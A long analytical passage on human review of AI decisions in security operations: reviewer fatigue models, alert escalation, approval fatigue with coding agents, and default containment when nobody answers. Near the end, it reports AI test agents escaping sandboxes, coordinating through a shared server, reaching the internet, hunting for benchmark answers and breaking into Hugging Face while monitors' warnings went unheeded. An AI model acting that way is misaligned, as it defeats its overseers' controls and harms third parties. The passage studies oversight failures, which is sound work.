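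$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of requests so far and $C$ is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Her chance is 90% on the 30th request, 60% on the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions, 83 of which Turan had labeled dangerous. At each threshold, the simulation counted the dangerous actions that either the guard let through or the tired reviewer approved. The best escalation rate is the one with the lowest count.

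| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than the best policy at every reviewer capacity. But when the reviewer could handle only 25 requests well, the best policy still sent her 80. The guard was poor at judging these difficult actions, so a tired reviewer was often better than none.

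No real people took part. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. In a separate test of whether reviewers agree about risk, three AI personas agreed only moderately. The cautious persona labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87.

The result also depends on the order of the requests. In Turan's formula, harmless requests do damage only by pushing dangerous ones further back in the queue. If the reviewer took the riskiest requests first, adding more low-risk ones could never reduce the number of attacks she caught. A SOC could therefore avoid some of the harm by sorting its queue by risk. Sorting would help less if analysts became careless with the whole queue because most of it was harmless. It is also impractical for urgent containment requests, which analysts must answer as they arrive.

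An attacker can tire a reviewer by flooding her with harmless actions before the dangerous one. Turan simulated this with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of getting the dangerous one approved. When it escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to make mistakes. The simulation assumes that the dangerous action always reaches the reviewer, so it ignores the risk that a more permissive guard lets the action through without escalating it.

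### When reviewing everything lowers detection

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, also find that full review catches fewer attacks, but their analysts never tire. Three automatic detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of benign events. Analysts review a random share of the flagged alerts and cancel those they think are false. The system acts on all the others automatically, for example by isolating a computer. The share of attacks it acts on is

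$$D = P_D\,\bigl[\,p\,d_H + (1 - p)\,\bigr]$$

where $P_D$ is the share of attacks that the detectors flag, $p$ is the share of alerts that analysts review, and $d_H$ is the share of attacks that analysts recognise. The same formula gives false alarms, with benign events in place of attacks.

Aljumaily and colleagues assume that analysts recognise 90% of attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. When analysts review 12% of alerts, the system acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of benign events. When they review everything, it acts on 88.5% of attacks and 0.7% of benign events.

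Detection falls because an analyst in this model can cancel a response but can't add a detection, so each attack she misjudges lowers detection. The next table applies the formula at different levels of analyst accuracy, and its last column uses a different rule for alerts that nobody reviews.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Analysts recognise 80% of attacks | 90% (the paper's assumption) | 99% | 90%, but unreviewed alerts are closed |
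|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 11% |
| 25% | 93% | 96% | 98% | 22% |
| 100% | 79% | 89% | 97% | 89% |

If analysts recognise 99% of attacks, having them review every alert barely reduces detection. How a SOC treats unreviewed alerts matters even more. If it closes them or leaves them unread, reviewing more alerts catches more attacks, unless fatigue outweighs the gain.

Reviewing every event can also be worthwhile even though it misses more attacks. In the paper's example, 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events include 200 attacks. Reviewing all events instead of 12% of them misses about 17 more attacks but prevents about 1,170 automatic actions against innocent users and machines. Full review is the better choice unless a missed attack does roughly 70 times as much harm as a wrong action. If only one event in 10,000 is an attack, this ratio rises to about 14,000.

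Aljumaily and colleagues recommend enough capacity to review some but not all decisions; however, their formulas do not support this. Both error rates change linearly with the share of decisions reviewed. If the harm from each type of error is fixed, reviewing either everything or nothing therefore minimizes total harm.

The assumption that analysts would confirm 5% of the AI's wrong "malicious" verdicts looks optimistic. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts confirmed 54% of the wrong "malicious" ones. At that rate, full review would leave false alarms at 7.7% instead of 0.7%.

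### Assigning cases to people with limited time

Reviewers are interchangeable in both models. Researchers who study "learning to defer" instead build systems that assign each case to either the AI or a particular person.

When time is limited, it is sometimes better to send a case to someone other than the person who is best at it. Suppose Anna judges 95% of sign-in alerts and 90% of malware alerts correctly, while Ben judges 90% of sign-in alerts and 60% of malware alerts correctly. One alert of each kind arrives, and each analyst has time for one. If Anna takes the sign-in alert and Ben takes the malware alert, they can expect to make 1.55 correct decisions between them. If Anna takes the malware alert and Ben takes the sign-in alert, they can expect 1.80.

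Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve this problem for a whole batch of cases at once. Their system chooses the assignments that maximise

$$\sum_i \sum_j p_{ij}\,a_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the estimated chance that decision-maker $j$ (a person or the AI) judges case $i$ correctly, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if that decision-maker gets the case and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and nobody gets more cases than they have time for. During training, the system gives more weight to cases where a mistake would cost more.

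To estimate these chances, the system needs a history of cases that records each case's details, who judged it, what they decided and the right answer. It also needs each person's case limit for the current period. One person's verdict per case is enough, whereas most earlier methods needed a verdict from every person on every case.

In tests on bank-fraud alerts, this approach reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the nine fraud analysts were computer simulations. The system also had about 2,900 past decisions from each of them. In one version of the test, about 11% of the alerts were fraud, so each simulated analyst had judged around 330 frauds. If one security alert in 10,000 is an attack, an analyst with 2,900 past decisions has probably never seen one, so the system could not estimate how often she misses them.

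Alves and colleagues also advise training the AI on every kind of case, including those it will normally pass to people. Otherwise it will be worst at those cases, which it has to decide itself when staff are away.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe a system that accounts for fatigue. It decides whether to send a person a case based on the case itself and how many she has already handled that session. It assumes that her performance improves as she warms up and then declines, and it keeps her share of the cases close to a chosen limit. In tests on four sets of images, it performed better than methods that ignore fatigue.

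These people were simulated too, and their errors depended only on how many images they had seen, not on how difficult each image was. They did not recover during a session, so the test did not measure the effect of breaks. Zhang and colleagues say their system does not need each person's own fatigue curve, because it learned from a range of possible curves. They tested that claim only on curves with the same general shape.

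A SOC without detailed records can still limit how many requests each analyst gets in a shift. It can also give the most doubtful cases to whoever has handled the fewest so far.

### Do people really approve without looking?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to approval requests after answering many of them. The best measurements come from people who use AI coding agents and who, like security analysts, answer a stream of mostly harmless requests.

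Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

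Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, but the company does not report how many safe commands it would have blocked in the same test. Anthropic sells the agent and published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automatic check.

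The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, although the people who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan's model assumes a perfect reviewer at the start, so it may overstate what an organisation gains by sending fewer requests. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Security analysts whose job is to look for attacks should do better, as those in Microsoft's trial did.

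Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on each piece of AI-written code by the end. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the code improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers would have less to comment on.

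Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how risky automatic approval is.

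People who turn off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong. People may also approve actions frequently without trusting the agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing information because of time pressure, fatigue or the volume of information.

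### Making each request easier to judge

An organisation can also improve the requests without reducing their number. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24% when the prompt explained the consequences. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since a plain log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The difference between the log and the explanatory prompt could be due to chance.

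The longer prompts also made people more cautious about safe requests, reducing approval of them from 92% to 86%. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. In a SOC where nearly all requests are safe, refusing an extra 6% of them could be a considerable drawback.

### Grouping related alerts

Linking alerts that may have the same cause, called correlation, is a standard part of the screening methods that Ndichu and colleagues survey. The break-in at the Illinois research facility set off 1,101 alerts. Grouped into a single case, they would have required one decision, and the analyst would have seen the sequence of events instead of fragments. Grouping would not have helped with the attack that set off only one alert.

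Grouping alerts also gives an analyst fewer chances to catch an attack. Suppose an attack sets off 12 alerts and a hurried analyst has a 20% chance of recognising each one. If her judgements were independent, she would catch the attack 93% of the time. If the alerts are grouped into a single case, one wrong verdict closes all 12. In practice the loss is smaller, because an analyst who dismisses one of the alerts will often dismiss the others too. The greater danger is a grouping rule that combines an attacker's alerts with those from a harmless scanner.

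Grouping alerts works best when they come from the same machine or account within a short period, and when the analyst can split the group. She should use some of the time she saves to read the larger case more carefully.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

A person can approve a plan once instead of approving every step. In the earlier example of the accounts clerk, one request could cover ending her sessions, disabling her account and isolating her laptop. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this arrangement in both research systems and commercial products. The coding agent Devin, for instance, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code.

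Reviewing a plan can reveal dangers that can't be seen in the separate steps. In Turan's example, an agent reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file, and each step might look acceptable by itself.

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. However, users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the higher rejection rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

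The agent may also depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. Approving a plan is safe only if software prevents the agent from going beyond it. In the clerk's case, the approval should name her account and laptop and expire after a set time, and the system should need new approval before touching any other machine.

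### Saving people for irreversible actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a rule under which the software always blocks certain dangerous actions, always allows certain low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The organisation sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

Anthropic promotes its automatic check for most other actions but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This rule depends on correctly identifying which actions are high-stakes. Isolating a laptop, for example, is usually easy to reverse, but not if its owner is in the middle of an operation that cannot be restarted.

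An analyst can reopen a closed alert, but has no reason to unless something else goes wrong. A SOC that reserves human review for irreversible containment actions therefore protects itself against the AI's false positives but not its false negatives.

### What about the cases nobody checks?

Sending fewer requests means that nobody looks at the rest. In the example at the start of the section, cutting the number from 500 to 100 raises the share of attacks that never reach the analyst from 1% to 10%. Even a tired analyst might have noticed some of those attacks if they had been sent.

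Sending an analyst fewer requests can stop more attacks, because an analyst with 500 requests is not really checking them. With 500 requests, 99 of every 100 attacks reach her, but she misses about 59 of those, so about 60 get through in total. With 100 requests, only 90 attacks reach her, but she misses about 22 of them, so about 32 get through.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which sending only selected cases for human review caught about 15% more hidden misbehaviour by AI systems than reviewing everything, at the same false alarm rate. This was one comparison at one setting, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a security operations centre.

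How convincing the reply is depends on how much care the analyst loses. If she would still recognise more than 68% of the attacks among 500 requests, sending all 500 would be better. An organisation that has not measured what share of attacks its analysts recognise at that volume cannot know whether sending every request would be better.

The objection is also right if the organisation can add people. Five analysts with 100 requests each would see 99% of attacks and recognise 75% of those, or 74% of all attacks. That is better than any row of the table, so the limit that matters is on requests per person, not on the total. An organisation that cannot afford five analysts can replace a few of the 100 requests with randomly chosen low-risk cases, so that an attacker can no longer be sure nobody will look at low-risk activity.

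## What should happen when nobody answers?

Suppose the on-call manager is asleep, and a request to disable the accounts clerk's account has been waiting on her phone for ten minutes. Leaving the account open is also a choice, even if nobody at the company made it deliberately. When the response window closes, the system can contain the suspected attack, do nothing, ask somebody else, or take a smaller, easily reversed step, such as ending the clerk's sessions and requiring a new password. Asking somebody else only postpones the question, because that person may not answer either.

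Containment is usually the better default for laptops and ordinary accounts, because containing one by mistake does much less harm than the attack it might stop. For a server that the whole business relies on, the choice is much less clear and depends on how likely the attack is and how soon somebody could undo a mistake.

### How providers set the default

Companies that monitor other organisations' systems have to agree with each customer what they may do without its approval. Sophos's *MDR threat response* describes three modes for managed detection and response (MDR), a monitoring service that can also act against attacks. Under Notify Only, staff do a limited investigation and tell the customer what they found, but cannot contain anything. Under Authorize, they contain the attack at once and inform the customer afterwards. Under Collaborate, they need written authorisation before they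 act. A customer who chooses Collaborate can also tick a box that lets staff switch to Authorize if they have phoned every contact and nobody has acknowledged.

That box determines whether staff can act when no contact answers. If it isn't ticked, an attack on a customer whose contacts are all asleep continues until one of them wakes up. Sophos illustrates Collaborate with a ransomware attack on a customer who is on holiday without a laptop, or at home with a sick child, and who gives permission. The case of a customer who doesn't answer the phone is harder. The guidance for groups of companies is also ambiguous. Sophos' *MDR settings* first describes Collaborate as a mode in which staff act if they can't reach the contacts, then tells customers to tick the box to authorise this. A customer who reads only the first part could believe she has authorised staff to act when she hasn't.

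At Microsoft, what happens when nobody answers depends on the product. In its Defender Experts service, Microsoft's analysts investigate incidents for customers. According to Microsoft's *Managed detection and response*, they can isolate a device or disable a user if the customer has given them Security Operator permission. Microsoft recommends this, but the default permission is read-only. Analysts with only that permission mark a confirmed attack "Awaiting Customer Action", and the customer gets an email and a Teams message. The investigation is over by then, but the attack can continue until the customer acts.

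Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, which protects individual computers, can remove malicious files by itself or wait for approval. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, from about 2024, a request counts as rejected if nobody answers it within seven days. Seven days is about 350 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. One intermediate setting requires approval only for files in the operating system's own folders, and the other requires it for all files outside temporary folders. Both let the software act alone where a mistake is least likely to break the computer.

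Microsoft used to ask for approval by default, but customers who joined from August 2020 onwards get full automation unless they change the setting. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft attributed the new default to more accurate malware detection, better infrastructure for automated investigation, and the option to undo any action. Microsoft also says customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers with less automation. But those customers chose their own settings and may differ in other ways, and the figure doesn't count harmless files removed by mistake.

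Microsoft describes a more cautious process for email. The software proposes steps such as soft-deleting a message, which leaves it recoverable, or turning off forwarding to outside addresses, but takes them only after a member of the security team approves. A company whose Microsoft tools respond automatically on its laptops may therefore wrongly believe that they do the same for email.

Other providers rely mainly on pre-authorisation. Bitdefender's *Pre-approved Actions* lists 13 actions, including isolating a computer, disabling a user and deleting an email. In Bitdefender's two standard services, all 13 are on unless the customer asks for a change, and remote access to run commands is always on. Defender Experts customers pre-authorise nothing unless they change their settings.

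Critical Insight's *Rapid Quarantine* lets the customer decide for each machine or account whether staff should isolate it at once, ask for approval first, or only contact the customer. Critical Start's rules can also depend on the type of device and other conditions, and can combine several steps, such as a containment action followed by a call to the customer. In an older version of Rapid7's service, customers who had connected the messaging program Slack could speed up or cancel a containment action before it ran. If they did neither, the action went ahead.

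Deepwatch publishes an example of a full set of rules, which each customer can alter. The automatic actions apply only to high-risk cases.

| Target | Office hours | Nights and weekends | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employees' accounts | After an analyst approves | Automatic | Reset password, end sessions |
| Employees' computers | After an analyst approves | Automatic | Stop a program, isolate the computer |
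| Executives' accounts | Watch only | Watch only | None |
| Company servers | Watch only | Watch only | None |

People who have permission to act on an alert also need the technical access to do it. Expel's *Auto Remediation Manual Fallback* covers cases in which an automatic action fails. Expel's analysts then try to do it by hand, but only if the customer has opted in and given them the necessary access. The standard set-up for isolating computers through CrowdStrike's product doesn't include that access, so the customer has to add it. An organisation could find this gap before an incident by testing isolation on a spare laptop.

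### When to contain without an answer

Let $p$ be the chance that the attack is real, $C$ the cost of containing something harmless, and $L$ the loss that containment would prevent if the attack is real. Containing costs $(1-p)C$ on average, and doing nothing costs $pL$. Containing is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

This has the same form as Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule for escalating an alert, but it uses the costs of an action instead of a verdict. The next table uses invented costs for two machines.

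| | $C$ | $L$ | Contain if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Payment server | $400,000 | $500,000 | 44% |

If each machine has a 10% chance of being under attack, the system should isolate the laptop and leave the server running, because a missed attack costs 250 times as much as a mistaken isolation for the laptop but only 1.25 times as much for the server.

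$L$ includes only the loss that containment can still prevent. Containment can't undo the theft of data that has already been copied, so $L$ shrinks while people wait and $C$ does not. An action worth taking at minute 5 may therefore not be worth taking at minute 90.

The rule requires an accurate probability, and an AI system's stated confidence often isn't accurate. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless event). Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Two of Google's AI models scored 0.25 and 0.18. A smaller model that Canale trained output a confidence of 90% in every answer.

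The accuracy of the estimate hardly matters for the laptop, because the system should isolate it even if an estimate of 10% is twenty times too high. For the server, true chances of 30% and 60% call for opposite actions, so an organisation needs some evidence of how often alerts with a given score have turned out to be attacks. Because its records contain so few real attacks, it may only be able to rate the chance as low, medium or high.

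An organisation can also set a threshold without realising it. Canale trained the small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to a person. Closing a real attack earned −1, and sending it to a person earned 0.5. If the chance of an attack is $p$, closing earns $1 - 2p$ on average and sending earns $0.5p$, so closing is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 40%, a threshold few security teams would choose. After each of the six training runs that used rewards of this kind, the model wrongly closed more alerts about unfamiliar attacks (43% to 86%) than it had before (36%). Canale suspects that the rewards caused this but could not prove it. Two of the six runs had a penalty five times as large for closing an attack, and only one of them improved on the matching run with the ordinary penalty.

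### Is it worth asking first?

Asking a person takes time, but the answer may prevent a mistake. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an attack is real, and containing a false alarm costs $100,000. If the attack is real, waiting ten minutes for an answer costs $20,000, and never containing it costs $500,000. A person who answers is right 90% of the time, whether or not the attack is real.

If somebody answers, the expected loss is

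$$0.3\,(0.9 \times 20{,}000 + 0.1 \times 500{,}000) + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 100{,}000 = 27{,}400$$

When nobody answers, the expected loss is $0.3 \times 20{,}000 + 0.7 \times 100{,}000 = 76{,}000$ dollars if the system contains the suspected threat and $0.3 \times 500{,}000 = 150{,}000$ dollars if it does nothing. The table combines these figures for a day when somebody answers 60% of requests and a night when somebody answers 10%.

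| | Day (60% answered) | Night (10% answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Contain at once | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Ask, then contain if nobody answers | $46,840 | $71,140 |
| Ask, then do nothing if nobody answers | $76,440 | $137,740 |

During the day, asking first saves about $23,000 compared with acting at once, provided that the system contains the threat when nobody answers. At night, asking first costs about $1,100 more, because the system usually waits and gets no answer. The two approaches cost the same when somebody answers 12% of requests.

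At night, the action taken when nobody answers matters much more than whether anybody asked. Doing nothing costs $66,600 more than containment. A sleeping manager's silence is no evidence that the sign-in was harmless, so if containment was justified before the call, it nearly always is afterwards. The threshold for containment rises only from 16.7% to 17.2%, because a little of the loss that containment could have prevented has already happened during the wait.

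With the same costs but a different chance of attack, the best policy changes:

| Chance that the attack is real | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 2% to 17% | Ask; do nothing if nobody answers | The same |
| 17% to 27% | Ask; contain if nobody answers | The same |
| 27% to 53% | Ask; contain if nobody answers | Contain at once |
| Above 53% | Contain at once | Contain at once |

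People are therefore most useful in the middle of the range, where the evidence leaves real doubt and their answer could change the outcome. If nobody answers an alert in the second row, doing nothing is a sensible default, even though many of those alerts look suspicious.

The example assumes that the manager who answers is better at spotting mistakes than she may be in practice. If she accepted "malicious" verdicts as often as the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial did (88% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones), asking by day and then containing would cost about $67,000, only $3,000 less than acting at once. A manager who approves half of all mistaken requests mostly adds delay, and a deadline may make her judgment worse.

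The example also treats each request in isolation. Someone who is woken by false alarms three times a week may stop answering, which makes later requests less useful. The example also assumes that containment always works, and it uses an average for the harm from waiting, although ten minutes may make no difference in one attack and be long enough for the whole theft in another.

### Human and automatic containment in a simulation

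Canale compared human review with automatic containment in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Over a day and a half, the simulation mixed 73 attacks with harmless activity that looked like them. Detection software raised the alerts, and an AI model classified each one as malicious, benign or in need of review.

When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 of the 73 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Under automatic containment, the system immediately isolated the suspected machine or account if the AI was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if the AI judged it benign, and sent the rest to a person. This contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, with 6 reviews a day. The system took 16 containment actions a day, and 2 of them were against harmless activity. In one case,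 it cut off an engineer who was dealing with an incident.

The detection software raised no alert for 34 of the attacks, so neither policy could have contained them. Of the other 39, human review contained 82% and automatic containment 44%. Most of that gap probably comes from alerts the AI closed. In separate tests on the same attacks, AI models that could close alerts left between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks with no open alert. The simulation is therefore better evidence against letting an AI close alerts that no human has read than against letting it contain attacks.

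An organisation could avoid accepting both by letting the AI contain threats when it is confident and sending everything else to a person. Canale did not test that combination. It would save much less work, because people would have to do up to 60 reviews a day instead of 6, but an attack that the AI misjudged would still reach somebody.

The two median times cover different attacks, so comparing them is not a fair test of speed. If the 17 attacks that the automatic policy contained were the most obvious, people would probably have handled those in less than 28.7 minutes too. The simulation also based reviewers' delays on a working-hours pattern, so it doesn't cover a night when nobody is on duty. Kohgadai's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 45 minutes. At that rate, 76 reviews would take 57 hours a day, which is the work of seven full-time analysts, for a company of 200.

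The wrongful actions would also look worse in a real company. The test company suffered about 49 attacks a day. If the other 14 daily actions were correct, 88% of the actions hit a real attack, which would justify isolating even the payment server in the earlier example. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the two daily mistakes stayed the same, only about one action in 15 would be correct. That would still justify isolating the laptop, whose threshold is 0.4%, but not the server, whose threshold is 44%.

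Canale also tried a stricter rule that required the AI to be 95% confident before acting. The system then took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. Over the day and a half, that is about 2 mistakes in 21 actions instead of 3 in 24, a difference too small to show that the stricter rule helps. If the AI's confidence had been accurate, at most about 1 of the 21 actions would have been wrong.

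Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which the AI is confident and a mistake would affect few people or systems. Permission to close alerts also needs limits. In a later version of the pipeline, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the AI could close any other alert only if it was at least 90% confident. Of the 127 attacks that the software detected in three simulated companies, 102 reached an analyst whatever the AI decided, and the better Google model missed none of the other 25. It missed four in three other simulated companies.

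### Smaller steps and how long a mistake lasts

Some containment actions are more drastic than others. VMware tells customers of its Carbon Black service that analysts take the least action needed to stop a threat and isolate a machine only as a last resort. Bitdefender's list includes both quarantining a suspicious file and deleting it, and only quarantine keeps the file intact if it turns out to be harmless.

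A small step can be better than either full containment or asking. Suppose, in the earlier example, that ending a user's sessions and resetting her password costs $5,000 if the sign-in was harmless and prevents 80% of the loss if it was not. The expected loss from doing this immediately is $33,500, which is lower than for any option in the table, day or night. The small step is better than full containment as long as it prevents more than about 56% of the loss.

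Whether this step prevents that much harm depends on the attack. Ending the sessions without resetting the password achieves little, because a thief who knows the password can sign in again, which is presumably why Deepwatch does both. Neither helps much if the thief has already installed a remote-access program on the laptop. The step may also warn the thief that somebody has noticed. It works best as a stopgap while the system tries to reach a person, who can then choose full containment.

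Reversibility lowers $C$ only if somebody is there to reverse the action. Automatic containment is attractive at night because nobody may be there to respond, but its mistakes also last longer for the same reason. Suppose an hour without the payment server costs $200,000, so the $400,000 in the earlier table represents two hours. If nobody able to restart the server answers the phone for six hours, wrongly isolating it costs $1.2 million, and the threshold for isolating it rises from 44% to 71%.

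An organisation that pre-authorises containment at night also has to decide who may end it at night. Microsoft lets staff release an isolated device with one click, and they can do it remotely because the device stays connected to the security software. But the device will stay isolated if the only person with permission to release it is the manager who didn't answer the first call.

### Systems that the software may not touch

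Most providers let customers exempt some machines and people. Rapid7 asks for a list during set-up and gives the example of the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's sign-in. Isolating it could lock out the whole company. Sophos customers can put sensitive devices in a separate group that Sophos staff cannot access, but this limits the staff's ability to investigate as well as to respond.

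Exempting a machine from automatic isolation amounts to setting its threshold at 100%, which the costs rarely justify. If the payment server has a 90% chance of being under attack, leaving it alone has an expected loss of $450,000, while isolating it by mistake costs only $40,000. An exemption leaves the most valuable machines with the least protection when nobody answers, so it makes sense only if the organisation doesn't trust the 90% estimate or somebody will always answer quickly.

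The same problem arises with executives' accounts. In Deepwatch's example, a thief who signs in at two in the morning triggers an automatic password reset if he uses a clerk's account, but nothing if he uses the finance director's. Locking the director out by mistake ($C$) is more expensive and embarrassing, but a thief can also do more damage with her account ($L$). If both harms are ten times as great as for the clerk, $C/(C+L)$ is the same, and so is the right default.

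A better reason to be careful with servers is that an attacker who knows that certain alerts shut down a server can trigger them on purpose, using the company's own defences to cause damage. An attacker gains little by getting a single laptop isolated in this way.

An exempt system still needs a default action, which might be a smaller step plus calls to more people. The organisation should check that the smaller step is available on that system. For instance, Bitdefender's staff can normally block traffic between a computer and a single outside address, but not on servers, where such a limited action would be most useful.

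### Nights, weekends and backup contacts

Deepwatch's example requires approval for ordinary accounts and computers by day but not at night or at weekends. This makes sense because fewer people answer at night, and isolating an office laptop disrupts less work while its owner is asleep. The second reason doesn't apply to a hospital ward or an online shop that sells around the clock, so a rule based only on the time of day would be wrong there.

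Backup contacts raise the chance of an answer, but the order of the calls matters. In Sophos' *MDR setup*, the customer must name one contact and can add two more, and staff call them in turn until one responds. Suppose each of three people independently has a 10% chance of answering at night, and each ten minutes of waiting costs another $20,000 in a real attack.

| Who the provider calls before containing | Expected loss at night |
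|---|---|
| Nobody | $70,000 |
| One contact | $71,140 |
| Three contacts in turn, ten minutes each | $72,940 |
| Three contacts at the same time | $62,830 |

Calling contacts one at a time makes things worse, because the attack continues during each unanswered call. Calling everyone at once gives a 27% chance that somebody answers within the first ten minutes. The gain would be smaller in practice, since three colleagues in one time zone tend to be asleep or away for a public holiday at the same time. Adding a contact in another time zone therefore helps more than adding a third colleague in the same office.

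Calling three people at once requires a rule for conflicting answers, such as acting on the first reply. It also wakes all three for every false alarm, which is tolerable for a few serious requests a year but not for several a week.

A shorter response window can also make asking worthwhile at night. If a five-minute wait loses $10,000 in a real attack, asking one person and then containing costs $68,170, slightly less than acting at once. This assumes the chance of an answer is still 10%. People need time to wake up and find the phone, so a shorter window may lower that chance, and below about 6% asking no longer costs less. A longer window is easier to justify by day, when more people answer.

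Somebody who is already awake can also make the decision. VMware requires two senior members of its team to approve each containment action, and a provider with night shifts can do this without waking the customer. The provider's staff can judge the evidence of an attack, but they may not know that the machine they are about to isolate runs payroll on the last night of the month. The customer has to include such facts in the pre-authorisation and update it when payroll moves to another machine.

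## What happened when real alerts were misjudged or left waiting?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in, first about 46 days ahead and last six days ahead, so nobody had to decide within minutes. Staff either misjudged the signs or did not get them to the people who ran the later response. Staff were short of time only afterwards, on 19 July, when agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems while an alert was still being investigated.

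Most of the details come from OpenAI's technical report on its own mistakes. Outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped check the key findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the report for leaving out employees' reasoning, so we know what staff decided but mostly not why they decided it.

### Alerts from a test that is supposed to attack things

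Three of the four warnings led back to ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computer environments. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they could fetch software from one internal server. They used that server as a message board and then to get out of the sandboxes.

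They were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board were among those 198.

A program that deliberately attacks systems will set off alarms. Most of these are presumably benign triggers, like the alerts that authorised testers caused at the Illinois research facility. An analyst's job is usually done once she traces an alert to an authorised test, and the habit of stopping there makes the decisions below easier to understand.

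| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Training continued | About 46 days before the break-in |
| 27 June (Saturday) | An agent scanning the internal network | Let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July (Sunday) | The software server had failed, and agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt it and restarted tests on 7 July | 6 days before |
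| 19 July (Sunday) | Unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests after five and a half hours | 8 days after |

### Late May: somebody noticed

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw some instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

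OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom the team told. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident, and that some of those signs should have triggered an earlier response.

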